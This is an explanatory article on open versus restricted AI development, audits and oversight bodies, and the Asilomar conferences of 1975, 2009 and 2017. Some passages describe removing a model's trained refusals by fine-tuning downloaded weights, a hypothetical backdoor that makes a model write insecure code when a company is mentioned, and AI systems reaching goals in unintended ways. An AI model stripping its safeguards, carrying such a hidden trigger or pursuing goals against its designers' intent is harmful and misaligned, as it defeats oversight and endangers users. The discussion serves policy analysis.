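# Open or restricted development of general-purpose AI, and public oversight of algorithmic systems

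## What openness, restriction and oversight mean for AI

General-purpose AI is software that can do many kinds of task, whereas an ordinary program does the one job its engineers wrote it for. The same product may summarise a contract, write computer code, describe a photograph and book a train ticket. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States develop some of the best-known examples, as do DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China.

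There are two main disputes about public control of AI. The first is about how developers should release powerful models. They can publish a model for anyone to download, keep it behind their own website, or widen access in steps while watching for harm (staged release). The second is about whether independent public bodies should inspect the software that people use and the software that employers and government offices use to make decisions about them. This second dispute also covers programs far simpler than ChatGPT. People on all sides appeal to "openness" but often mean different things by it.

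### Models and their weights

At the centre of a general-purpose system is a model, a mathematical function that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers train the model on examples rather than writing the rules it uses to answer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-commissioned review that more than 100 experts worked on, describes the model as layers of simple processing units joined by connections. A number called a weight records the strength of each connection. During training, the model produces an output for each example, and whenever the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the error smaller. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

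Further training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers reward the outputs they want and penalise the others, which also teaches the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon. Such trained refusals are one kind of safeguard, meaning a measure intended to stop a model from helping with harm. They are stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so anyone who can change the weights can also change the refusals.

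Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a set of files containing numbers, which anyone who has them can copy for almost nothing.

The model is only part of what most people use. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and software that screens content. Someone who downloads a model's weights gets the model without any filters that the developer runs around it on its own computers.

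### What a person can do with downloaded weights

Outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's website, app or programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. Each request goes to computers the developer controls, so the developer can refuse it, change the model overnight, raise the price or close the account. Anthropic screens requests to its closed models for signs of hacking or work on biological weapons and can shut down accounts, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting.

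An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A hospital could run such a model on its own machines, so that patient records stay in the building. A company can hire the cheapest hosting firm, or pay only for its own hardware and electricity. Either can also fine-tune the model by training it further on examples they choose, which permanently changes the weights of their copy. Bengio and colleagues mention models that developers have adapted in this way for minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking. Researchers can also look at the numbers inside the model as it works, which ordinary chat users cannot do.

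The same freedom covers uses that the developer would forbid. A person can fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, and the developer will not see it happen and has no account to close. The developer also cannot take the model back. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which stops many casual users, but copies on private drives remain. If the developer finds a flaw, it cannot make anyone install the repaired version.

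Anyone can download the largest open-weight models, but running them well takes a great deal of hardware. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a survey by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, reports that the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top of a widely used capability index. The best that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below the top.

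As of early December 2026, the strongest models available to the public are closed, led by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Raschka found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best downloadable model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trails by about three months.

### Open weights and open source

The term "open source" comes from software and has a strict meaning, though newspapers and companies often apply it to any downloadable model. Young (2026), in *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?*, traces that meaning to the free software movement of the 1980s and 1990s, whose founders held that users have a right to run, study and change a program, and to share copies of it, changed or not. To do this, users need the source code, the instructions that programmers write and can read.

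A trained model has no direct equivalent of source code. The code that runs it is short and fairly standard, and the weights, which hold what it learned in training, are unreadable as text. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the accepted definition of open source software, therefore had to decide what someone needs in order to change an AI system as freely as its makers can. Version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, from October 2024, keeps the freedoms of open source software: anyone may use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it. To make this possible, the developer must release the weights and other parameters, and the complete code for preparing the data, training the model and running it. The developer must also supply what the Initiative calls "data information", a description of the training data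 detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The most disputed issue in drafting the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI was the compromise of accepting a description of some training data instead of the data itself. According to the Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, developers must share data that they may legally pass on, and must say where to get data that is public or sold by a third party. For data that nobody may share, such as medical records, a detailed description is enough. Critics wanted all the data released without exception, because outsiders cannot otherwise reproduce a model or check it fully. The Initiative replied that such a rule would limit open source AI to the very small range of models that can be trained on freely shareable data, and would exclude it from medicine. Both points seem right, since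 a description lets a hospital build a similar model from its own patients' records but does not let anyone search the original records for errors.

Few well-known models meet even the compromise definition. When volunteers tested it on existing models, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. Meta's Llama 2, Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components or because of their legal terms. BLOOM, Starcoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed under different licences, so a developer can publish nearly everything and still fall short by restricting how people may use it. The Initiative treats these results as a learning exercise and does not certify models. The results are old, but more recent models also fall short. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the required information about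 data.

Developers usually hold back the training data, a full description of it, and the code that turned it into a model. Many also withhold the snapshots they save during training. This most affects people who want to know why a model behaves as it does. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes one case. Researchers added new facts to the training data of Olmo, a language model from the research institute Ai2, and watched how the model memorised and then forgot them. They could do so because Ai2 had published the data and the snapshots; the finished weights alone would have shown them only the end result.

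There are several levels of openness between a fully private model and a fully open one. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, treats Nvidia's Nemotron models as partly open because Nvidia releases much, but not all, of their training data. The table follows Bengio and colleagues' scale, with OLMo as the example in the last row.

| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
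| Fully closed | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one particular app or site | Midjourney v7 |
| API | Send it requests from other software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API with fine-tuning | Also adapt it, without receiving the weights | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open weights | Download, run and alter it | DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with limits on use | Also study and rerun the training, within the licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
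| Fully open | The same, with no limits on use | OLMo (Ai2) |

"Closed" covers the first four rows of the table. People sometimes confuse them, but an argument against releasing weights is not an argument against letting researchers fine-tune a model through an API. The definition of open source AI does not cover safety, because the Initiative treats responsible development as a separate issue. A model that nobody should have released can therefore satisfy every clause.

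### Access to a system and knowledge about it

So far openness has meant that people can get hold of a system. It can also mean that the public knows what the system is for and how it works, including what its developer trained it on, what uses the developer permits, who uses it, and what has gone wrong.

A developer can let people download a model while disclosing little about it, and the reverse is also possible. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored thirteen AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about matters such as data sources, computing power, forbidden uses and incidents of misuse. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all let people download their main models, yet they averaged 30, well below the overall mean of about 41. Writer, a firm that sells AI to businesses and did not offer its main model for download, finished among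 the top three with a score above 70.

These scores partly reflect companies' willingness to report on themselves. Wan and colleagues had to collect the information for six companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, and companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. But Meta was not one of the six, and its score had halved in a year. Releasing weights does not make a company secretive either, since IBM, which also releases its main model, scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history.

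Releasing a model's weights and publishing information about it are different kinds of openness, and open and closed developers can each claim the benefits of one while offering only the other. Downloadable weights let outsiders test a model in any way they like, which can uncover faults the developer never mentioned, but they do not show which companies have built the model into their products. A closed developer's published documents may cover that, but readers have to take much of it on trust.

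### Algorithmic systems in ordinary life

Algorithmic systems are software that makes, recommends or shapes decisions about people. Most people affected by these systems never choose them. For example, an employer that receives 3,000 applications for 20 jobs might buy a program that scores each application and passes the 200 with the highest scores to a recruiter. The other applicants get a rejection email. A benefits office might run a program every night that compares what claimants have declared with tax and payroll records, then marks some claimants for investigation or stops their payments.

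Algorithmic systems include more than AI. The Open Source Initiative uses the OECD's definition of an AI system, under which such a system "infers" from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. A benefits check that applies one fixed rule, such as "flag anyone whose declared income is a tenth below the payroll figure", infers very little, but it can still cut off someone's rent money by mistake. The harm to the claimant is the same whether the mistake came from a neural network or a fixed rule.

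General-purpose models complicate oversight further, since an employer can build its hiring filter on another organisation's language model. A rejected applicant then has two organisations to ask, the developer of the model and the employer who wrote the instructions and set the cut-off. Publishing the weights would do little to help the applicant, because any unfairness would show up in the pattern of who gets through, and only the employer has those records.

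### Audits and oversight bodies

An algorithm audit is a structured check of an algorithmic system against stated criteria, ideally by someone independent of its maker. The criteria have to be set first because an auditor can't check whether a system is simply "good". For the hiring filter, an auditor might test whether it selects equally qualified men and women at similar rates by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the name. For the benefits check, the auditor could draw a few hundred flagged claims at random, have experienced caseworkers decide them again, and count how often the program was wrong. An outsider might be able to run the first test without anyone's permission, but the second requires the agency's files.

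Audits of the companies that develop frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, also depend on access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) proposes that third parties with "deep, secure access to non-public information" assess developers' systems and practices against relevant standards and verify their claims about safety and security. Much outside scrutiny does not meet that condition, such as when a researcher tests a chatbot through an ordinary account.

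An oversight body is a continuing organisation, independent of developers, with standing to review, monitor or investigate their systems. Standing means that a statute, contract or public commitment gives the body some right to have its questions answered. An audit ends when the auditor delivers the findings, but an oversight body may carry out or commission audits, take complaints from rejected applicants or claimants, and return a year later to see whether anything has changed. A review board inside an AI company can do useful work, but it does not meet this definition because the company can dissolve it.

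The disputes over releasing AI models and inspecting algorithmic systems are both about who gets to check them. Openness lets anyone with the skill and hardware inspect a model. Under restriction, the public has to trust the developer. Under oversight, an appointed inspector sees what the public cannot, and the public has to trust the inspector instead. A government can combine these arrangements, for instance by sending inspectors to examine a closed model. It may need inspectors even where developers publish their models' weights, because the weights don't include records such as a benefits office's case files.

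## How researchers agreed on limits at Asilomar, and what AI took from it

Some people think the researchers who develop a powerful technology should set its limits themselves, because they understand it best and can change their rules as soon as they learn something new, which legislators rarely do. Supporters of this view usually cite a meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, where molecular biologists agreed on rules for a new kind of genetic experiment. AI researchers have since held two meetings there, in 2009 and 2017.

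### The fear about recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different sources. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to join genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to genes from bacteria. One step would have put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. As Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg that June to object that if the bacteria escaped and settled in someone's intestine, they might carry tumour genes with them. Berg consulted other scientists and, that autumn, postponed the step.

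The technique soon became much easier. In 1972 researchers in California found that an enzyme called EcoRI cuts DNA leaving "sticky" ends, which join to any other DNA cut the same way. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen used it to combine two sets of genes for antibiotic resistance and put the result into *E. coli*. When Boyer described this work at a conference in June 1973, someone called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." Those still there on the last morning voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy put Berg in charge.

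The result was a public letter in July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in which Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists worldwide to hold off voluntarily on two types of experiment. One was giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other was linking DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that worthwhile experiments would have to wait. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and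 Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium.

### The guest list and the vote

Berg took suggestions for whom to invite to the 1975 conference but chose the final list himself. About 90 of the guests were American and another 60 came from twelve other countries, including the Soviet Union. Nearly all were leading molecular biologists, and nobody attended on behalf of an organisation. Sixteen journalists came on condition that they published nothing until the conference ended. A few lawyers also spoke.

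The public had no representatives at the conference. Science for the People, an activist group whose members included bacterial geneticists, sent an open letter arguing that biologists could not regulate this work wisely on their own and that the moratorium should continue until the public had a say. The organisers handed out copies on the third morning, but participants never formally discussed the letter. The organisers had also kept military uses and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda.

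Even on laboratory safety, the guests lacked some of the expertise they needed. When one working group presented a long list of precautions, Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in intestinal infections, asked which of its members had ever handled organisms that could cause an epidemic. They admitted they had too little experience. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted the moratorium to end without the group's restrictions.

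On the last evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what courts might do to a scientist whose experiment hurt someone. Fredrickson thinks the lawyers' warnings made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. The organising committee wrote a statement overnight, and in the morning Berg hoped to get through it without formal votes. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, forced a vote by proposing the words "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Nearly everyone agreed. At lunchtime Berg called for a show of hands on the whole statement, and only four or five people opposed it, including Cohen, who objected because he had not seen the final wording.

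### Matching experiments to containment

The published version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), rests on the principle that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Containment could be physical, such as an airlock, or biological. Brenner had pressed the conference to consider bacteria so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory, and vectors (the viruses or rings of DNA that carry new genes into a cell) that could grow only in those bacteria. The statement sets out four levels of containment.

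| Risk level | Kind of experiment | Physical containment | Biological containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards are well understood and small | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | None specified |
| Low | Creates new organisms that are unlikely to spread differently or cause worse disease | No pipetting by mouth, staff-only access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols | Existing bacteria and vectors, until safer ones are available |
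| Moderate | Might create an agent that could cause disease or ecological damage | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, air pressure below that outside | Only bacteria and vectors that grow poorly outside the lab |
| High | Could create a severe hazard to staff or the public | Airlocks, showers on exit, treated air and waste | Rigorously tested bacteria and vectors that can grow only in the lab |

A researcher could look up the containment level for an experiment. Copying random pieces of DNA from a mammal called for moderate containment and weakened bacteria, because mammalian DNA might contain viruses that infect people. DNA from a frog usually needed only low containment. Some experiments remained off limits, including using DNA from highly dangerous germs and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

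Berg and colleagues described these assignments as provisional and expected later research to show that many of the hazards were smaller than they feared. But the experiments they were restricting were the ones most likely to show how dangerous the work was, so containment let scientists do most of them under strict conditions and loosen the conditions if nothing went wrong.

### From the conference to NIH guidelines

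The day after the conference ended, the NIH's new advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Fredrickson, the NIH's director, issued detailed guidelines on 23 June 1976. He later wrote the history of the conference, so he was judging events in which he had played a large part.

The NIH gave each type of experiment two ratings. The physical levels ran from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, with airlocks and protective clothing. The biological levels ran from EK1, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, to EK3. At EK2, researchers had to use a strain so disabled that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 also required them to confirm this by feeding the bacteria to animals.

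The guidelines were not law. Scientists followed them partly from professional duty and partly because the NIH paid for most of the research and could withdraw its money. Today, an institution that receives any federal funding for recombinant DNA research must apply the guidelines to all such research, including privately funded projects, according to *Innovation in biosafety oversight*. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected at the time that an agency that funded the work should not also regulate it. Between 1976 and 1979, members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills to regulate the research, but none passed, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

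By then no experiment with *E. coli* had caused harm, and the NIH eased the requirements for such work from January 1979. It relaxed them further in later years.

### What Grace found when she checked the story

Asilomar's admirers describe it as a case where scientists foresaw a danger and prevented it. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, tested that account for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. She used published histories and interviews, including two with the conference organisers Berg and David Baltimore.

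Grace's main finding is that the dangers were close to non-existent. Scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known this in 1975. Grace does not count the outcome against them, because preparing for an unlikely disaster can be sensible even if it never comes. But because the dangers were so small, Asilomar cannot show that the precautions would have worked. The weakened *E. coli* turned out to be hardier than its designers believed. Grace also points out that if a catastrophic organism were escaping about once a month, halving the escape rate would delay the disaster by only another month.

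There is better evidence that scientists can restrain themselves. Researchers kept to the moratorium although nobody enforced it and some of them disagreed with it. Companies also followed the later guidelines. Grace attributes their compliance to social pressure and their own incentives, while the National Library of Medicine says the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies compelled them. If the Library is right, the companies' compliance is weaker evidence that self-regulation works.

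Grace also found lasting benefits. Many people entering the field were chemists with little training in handling microbes, and the conference forced them to learn safer habits. It also won scientists public trust and helped them avoid regulation, which she counts as a gain for scientists but not necessarily for everyone else.

Grace is more critical of how the scientists reached their decisions. Berg, Watson and the organiser Maxine Singer all noticed that people thought their own experiments were safe and other people's were not. Pollack told an interviewer that he would probably have explained away his worries if his own work had been at stake. The organisers kept editing the statement after the vote, and some participants disliked the changes. Cohen and Boyer later described an atmosphere so unpleasant that scientists were afraid to vote as they wished. Grace doubts that such a group would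 have stopped a large part of its own research if the evidence of danger had been worrying but inconclusive.

### AI researchers at Asilomar in 2009 and 2017

The first AI meeting at Asilomar set no limits. Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, convened a panel of leading researchers to consider the long-term effects of their work, and its members met there in February 2009. Horvitz and Selman (2009) say in their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, that they chose the site mainly for its beauty and partly for its symbolism. They shared the aim of social responsibility with the biologists who had met there in 1975, but saw no similar emergency. The biologists had just gained a startling new power, whereas AI researchers often complained that their field was moving too slowly.

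The panel was sceptical that AI would undergo an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, or that people would lose control of it on a large scale. Its members suggested telling the public how unlikely these outcomes were, but they wanted more research on checking how complex systems behave, and on the chance that criminals or hostile governments would use AI in malicious software. Bart Selman, who chaired the panel with Horvitz, later reported that many AI researchers had changed their minds within five years. In a talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, he said that progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically, mainly because machines were at last learning to see and hear.

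In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, held a conference called Beneficial AI for AI researchers, company founders, economists, lawyers and philosophers. The conference produced a list of 23 principles. According to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), its staff collected views from existing reports, condensed them into a draft list, and revised it after surveying the guests. At Asilomar, small groups argued over the wording, sometimes producing several versions of one principle. The organisers then polled everyone on every version and kept only principles that at least 90% supported.

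Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), by a blogger who attended, describes most of the draft principles as "generic platitudes", though people at some tables nearly came to blows over them. A 90% threshold favours statements that people can sign while disagreeing about their implications. For example, Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with the principle against assuming any upper limit on AI's future abilities. But he thought it implied that superhuman AI was imminent, an idea he considered a distraction from job losses and terrorism.

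Several entries in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) bear on openness and oversight:

- **Races:** Under principle 5, teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Principle 18 opposes an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons.
- **Transparency:** Principle 4 favours a culture of trust and transparency, but only among researchers and developers. Under principle 7, it should be possible to find out why an AI system caused harm.
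- **Auditing:** Under principle 8, a system involved in a court's decision should give an explanation that a "competent human authority" can audit.
- **Control:** Principle 22 requires strict safety measures for AI that rapidly improves or copies itself.

The 2017 Asilomar principles, which more than 5,700 people have signed, do not address whether developers should publish a model's code or weights. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did cover the role of openness in a talk at the meeting, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre where he worked. The principles also do not name anyone to check whether developers follow them. The 1975 statement specified which gloves biologists should wear and which experiments they should avoid, but AI developers could read the 2017 principles without having to change how they worked.

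### Objections to rule by invitation

Blue and Hogan argue in *Getting democracy wrong* (2024) that the 2017 meeting copied the worst feature of the 1975 one. In both cases, a small group of invited experts decided which dangers mattered, and the public could only react. They consider the AI meeting worse because many of the people involved stood to make money from the technology. They list well-known critics of the industry who were absent, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender. They also accuse the Future of Life Institute of using the principles to promote longtermism at the expense of people whom algorithmic systems already harm. Longtermism is the view that protecting people in the distant future is a moral priority.

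The last charge seems overstated. Only five of the 23 principles appear under the heading "Longer-term Issues", and others concern privacy, courts and sharing the economic gains. The objection to the guest list is harder to answer. Berg and Baltimore have defended the 1975 conference by saying that it worked because they confined it to scientific questions the guests could settle. Berg also thought that the journalists kept it from looking like a secret meeting. The first defence fits a question such as whether a strain of bacteria can survive in a sewer, but not principles about shared prosperity or human values, on which AI researchers have no special authority.

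Events after 1975 also give some reason to doubt that public involvement would have stopped the research. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the mayor feared that a "Frankenstein" might crawl out of a laboratory, Harvard and MIT paused some experiments while a board of eight citizens studied the matter. Time's *Doomsday* reported that the city then let the work resume under rules only slightly stricter than the NIH's. In 1978 the government asked for lay members on the NIH's advisory committee. Fredrickson feared that they would not understand the science, but came to think that they had eased the political conflict.

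Some of the original organisers have since accepted part of the criticism. Many of them attended a third Asilomar meeting in 2000, this time with historians, ethicists and government officials. According to Blue and Hogan, participants agreed that the 1975 model no longer suited biotechnology, because opinion had become too polarised and too many scientists had commercial interests. A fiftieth-anniversary meeting in February 2025 again included people from outside biology and covered the use of AI in biology. The organisers still chose the guests, though they invited a much broader group than Berg had.

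Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who has written on AI safety and supports open source AI, objected to the content of the 2017 principles and would not sign them. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 2017), he calls principles 7 and 8 helpful but much too narrow, since they cover only accidents and court decisions. Advanced AI could influence people's opinions in ways too subtle for them to notice, so he wants developers to tell everyone what every advanced system is for and how it works. Otherwise the public has to trust "technology elites" to interpret vague phrases such as "human values". Hibbard was a guest at a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico but not at Asilomar, where he says he would have argued for a stronger rule.

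Hibbard considers the objection that such transparency would teach criminals to build dangerous AI. He answers that respectable companies hide misconduct too, as Volkswagen did when it used secret software to conceal its cars' emissions. He adds that criminals would need large amounts of computing power and data, which governments could detect. This reply still works fairly well for publishing a system's purpose and general design, because someone who knows the design must still gather the data and pay for the training. It does not work for publishing weights, because anyone who downloads them can skip the training that Hibbard expected would expose criminals. A developer could meet much of his demand and still keep the weights private, but the 2017 principles do not require even that much disclosure.

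### How far the analogy holds

Grace reports that Martin Rees, the British astronomer, suspects agreement came more easily in 1975 because the field was small. The field developing the strongest AI models is also small, because few companies can afford it. But the leaders of those companies work in rival countries, and the guests at the 2017 conference were mostly American and European. Slate Star Codex noted that they lacked good contacts among Chinese and Russian researchers and asked readers for introductions. Chinese companies now release the best open-weight models. Once a company releases a model, far more people can misuse it than could meet to agree on limits.

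Commercial interest is a larger difference. Most of the biologists worked at universities or public institutes, although Cohen and Boyer's technique later brought them the first biotechnology patent. The leading AI developers are companies that compete to sell their models. Berg warned in 2008 that scientists should reach an understanding with the public early, because once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late". Grace's evidence is a little more hopeful. She found that firms followed the NIH guidelines more rigorously than most universities did, and that they had money for safety and good reasons to comply. But those firms were following existing rules, and AI companies would have to agree on theirs while competing with each other.

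The NIH could also ask a laboratory to install an airlock and stop its grant if it refused. The threat of losing a research grant would mean little to the developers of leading AI models, because private investors and customers pay for most of that development. A government could attach conditions to university grants, but it would need laws or some other kind of pressure to reach the companies with the strongest models.

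US health agencies developed the biologists' containment scheme into the four biosafety levels that laboratories still use. In 2023 Anthropic modelled its "AI Safety Levels" on them, with stricter precautions for more capable models. Keeping a model's weights on guarded computers and screening users' requests resemble physical containment. A developer can tighten or loosen such measures as it learns more, much as the NIH did.

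Biological containment is harder to copy in AI. The disabled *E. coli* carried its weakness in its genes, which gave some protection even if the bacteria escaped the laboratory. The closest equivalent in AI is a model's trained refusals, which are part of every copy of the weights. But the biologists were mainly guarding against accidents and did not have to worry that someone would collect escaped bacteria and restore their strength. Someone who downloads a model can remove its refusals by fine-tuning it.

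## The case for open development

Supporters of open development mostly accept that a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, but many think leaving powerful AI with a few companies or governments is more dangerous. They make several independent arguments for publication: it helps people find errors, discourages corruption, spreads power, lowers costs, and leaves users in charge of their data and tools. Between 2008 and 2016, advocates were mainly discussing source code and designs for future AI. Today the dispute is mostly about model weights, and some of the older reasoning does not apply well to them.

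### Corruption and concentrated power

In *Open Source AI* (2008), Hibbard notes that people let experts decide things for them. Citizens rely on officials and shareholders on managers, but these agents may serve their own interests. The usual protection is to make them disclose what they do. Hibbard argues that the people who design and pay for superhuman AI will be acting for all of humanity, "whether they like it or not". He therefore wants law and public opinion to treat them as humanity's agents, and he thinks this requires them to publish their designs.

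He feared that machines would do every job more efficiently than people, which would enrich their owners and leave most others with no way to earn a living. The rich might also buy artificial extensions to their brains, until ordinary people could no longer follow political debate.

Hibbard accepts that secrecy about nuclear and biological weapons has arguably helped humanity, but he thinks AI is different. An elite has reasons not to use such weapons, because doing so would destroy productive capacity and cost the elite its legitimacy. If it used AI selfishly, it would gain power without destroying productive capacity, and it could use the AI to stop anyone else from building one. This is a good reason not to trust the owners of AI, but it does not show that publication is safe. If a general-purpose model can help someone make a biological weapon, the case for secrecy about weapons applies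 to the model too.

The founders of OpenAI also worried about concentrated power. In a May 2015 email reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". OpenAI (2015) launched that December as a non-profit that wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". It promised to share any patents and to encourage its researchers to publish papers and code.

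Musk and Altman explained the choice in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which Alexander (2015) quotes in *Should AI Be Open?*. Musk said that some people favour many AIs and others a small number, and that "probably many is good". Altman wanted AI to strengthen individuals and be free to everyone, because he saw the alternative as a single entity far more powerful than any human.

Scott Alexander, who wrote the Slate Star Codex blog, doubted that concentration was the greater danger. He pointed out that Microsoft had dominated operating systems without taking over the internet, and that governments can regulate a company or break it up before it rivals them. His argument is reasonable if a company's power grows slowly, but weaker if the government itself controls the AI. Hibbard distrusted both political and corporate leaders.

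AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that keeping the best models closed would leave users and businesses dependent on a handful of firms for paid services. Publishing the weights ends a firm's control over the existing model, but the firm still decides whether to publish the next one. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI now offers mostly closed models. How much restrictions strengthen the largest firms in practice is a separate empirical question.

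### Many people searching for errors

Hibbard's argument about errors came out of a dispute over whether anyone could prove an AI safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who led the organisation that became MIRI, hoped to prove mathematically that an AI would stay friendly to humans however much it changed. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, argued that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky replied that he only wanted to prove something about its intentions. Hibbard objected that an AI has to store and carry out its intentions using physical machinery, so a proof about them is also a proof about the physical world. He thought that without a guarantee, the next best protection was to have as many intelligent people as possible look for flaws in the design. And if someone produced a proof, it might contain mistakes that other mathematicians would find only if they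 could read it.

In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt apply a software saying known as Linus's law: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." They argue that a closed team's code rarely gets as much criticism as a public project's, and that outside theorists cannot find the flaws in a design they have never seen. Goertzel and Pitt were working on OpenCog, an open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

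Four years later, in *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Goertzel, Hibbard and colleagues asked the public to sign a petition for openness. They pointed out that experimental AI systems had already achieved their goals in ways their designers did not want, and hoped that computer scientists everywhere would find and fix such faults. They also wanted developers to disclose what their systems were for, so that people could notice and resist hidden persuasion, a request Hibbard repeated in 2017. If the public learned of military uses, they argued, it might press for treaties like those against chemical weapons.

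Linus's law assumes that people can read what a developer publishes. A programmer who finds a line of source code that lets in anyone who types a secret password can see what the line does and delete it. But if a developer secretly trains a model to write insecure code whenever a prompt mentions a particular company, no line in the weights contains that instruction. The behaviour depends on a great many numbers, most of which also affect the model's other outputs. To discover it, an outsider would have to guess the company's name or notice something odd in the model's internal activity.

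Having the weights helps with this search, because an outsider can then run millions of prompts without the developer's knowledge, take measurements inside the model and retrain it to see what changes. These methods are valuable, but they are experiments, which are slower and less conclusive than reading a program.

Models are also harder to repair than ordinary software. A Linux contributor can propose a correction of a few lines, which other programmers check before it goes into the next version. Correcting a model usually means training it further, which may change its behaviour elsewhere. A large community might therefore discover that a model misbehaves without learning why or how to stop it. Even with ordinary software, having many potential readers doesn't guarantee that someone will find a flaw quickly. The Heartbleed flaw was in OpenSSL, an open-source program that protected much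 of the web's traffic, for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014.

An AI model is more comparable to open source code when the developer publishes the training data and methods as well as the weights, as Ai2 did with Olmo, because outsiders can then look for the origin of a fault. The argument that more reviewers will find more faults therefore supports this fuller openness much better than it supports releasing weights alone. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* calls for truly open source models for science and society.

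### Whether good users outweigh bad ones

Levy asked Musk and Altman whether "Dr. Evil" could use OpenAI's work. Musk said they had debated this a good deal. Altman answered that most humans are good and that "the collective force of humanity can contain the bad elements". He likewise expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor, but thought nothing could counter a single dominant AI that went wrong or came under a bad actor's control.

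The first part of Altman's answer is about how many good people there are, but the outcome also depends on how much harm each person can do or prevent. Suppose that one user in 10,000 wants to cause harm. Good users then outnumber bad ones by 9,999 to one, but the good outweighs the harm only if the average bad user does less than 9,999 times as much harm as the average good user prevents or makes up for. That seems likely for spam but could easily be false for an infectious disease, where one successful attack might kill millions.

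Most good users also do no defensive work. A million people using a model for homework, for example, do nothing to protect a hospital's network. Defenders may have to succeed every time. If they stop 99% of attacks and 100 people each make one independent attempt, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

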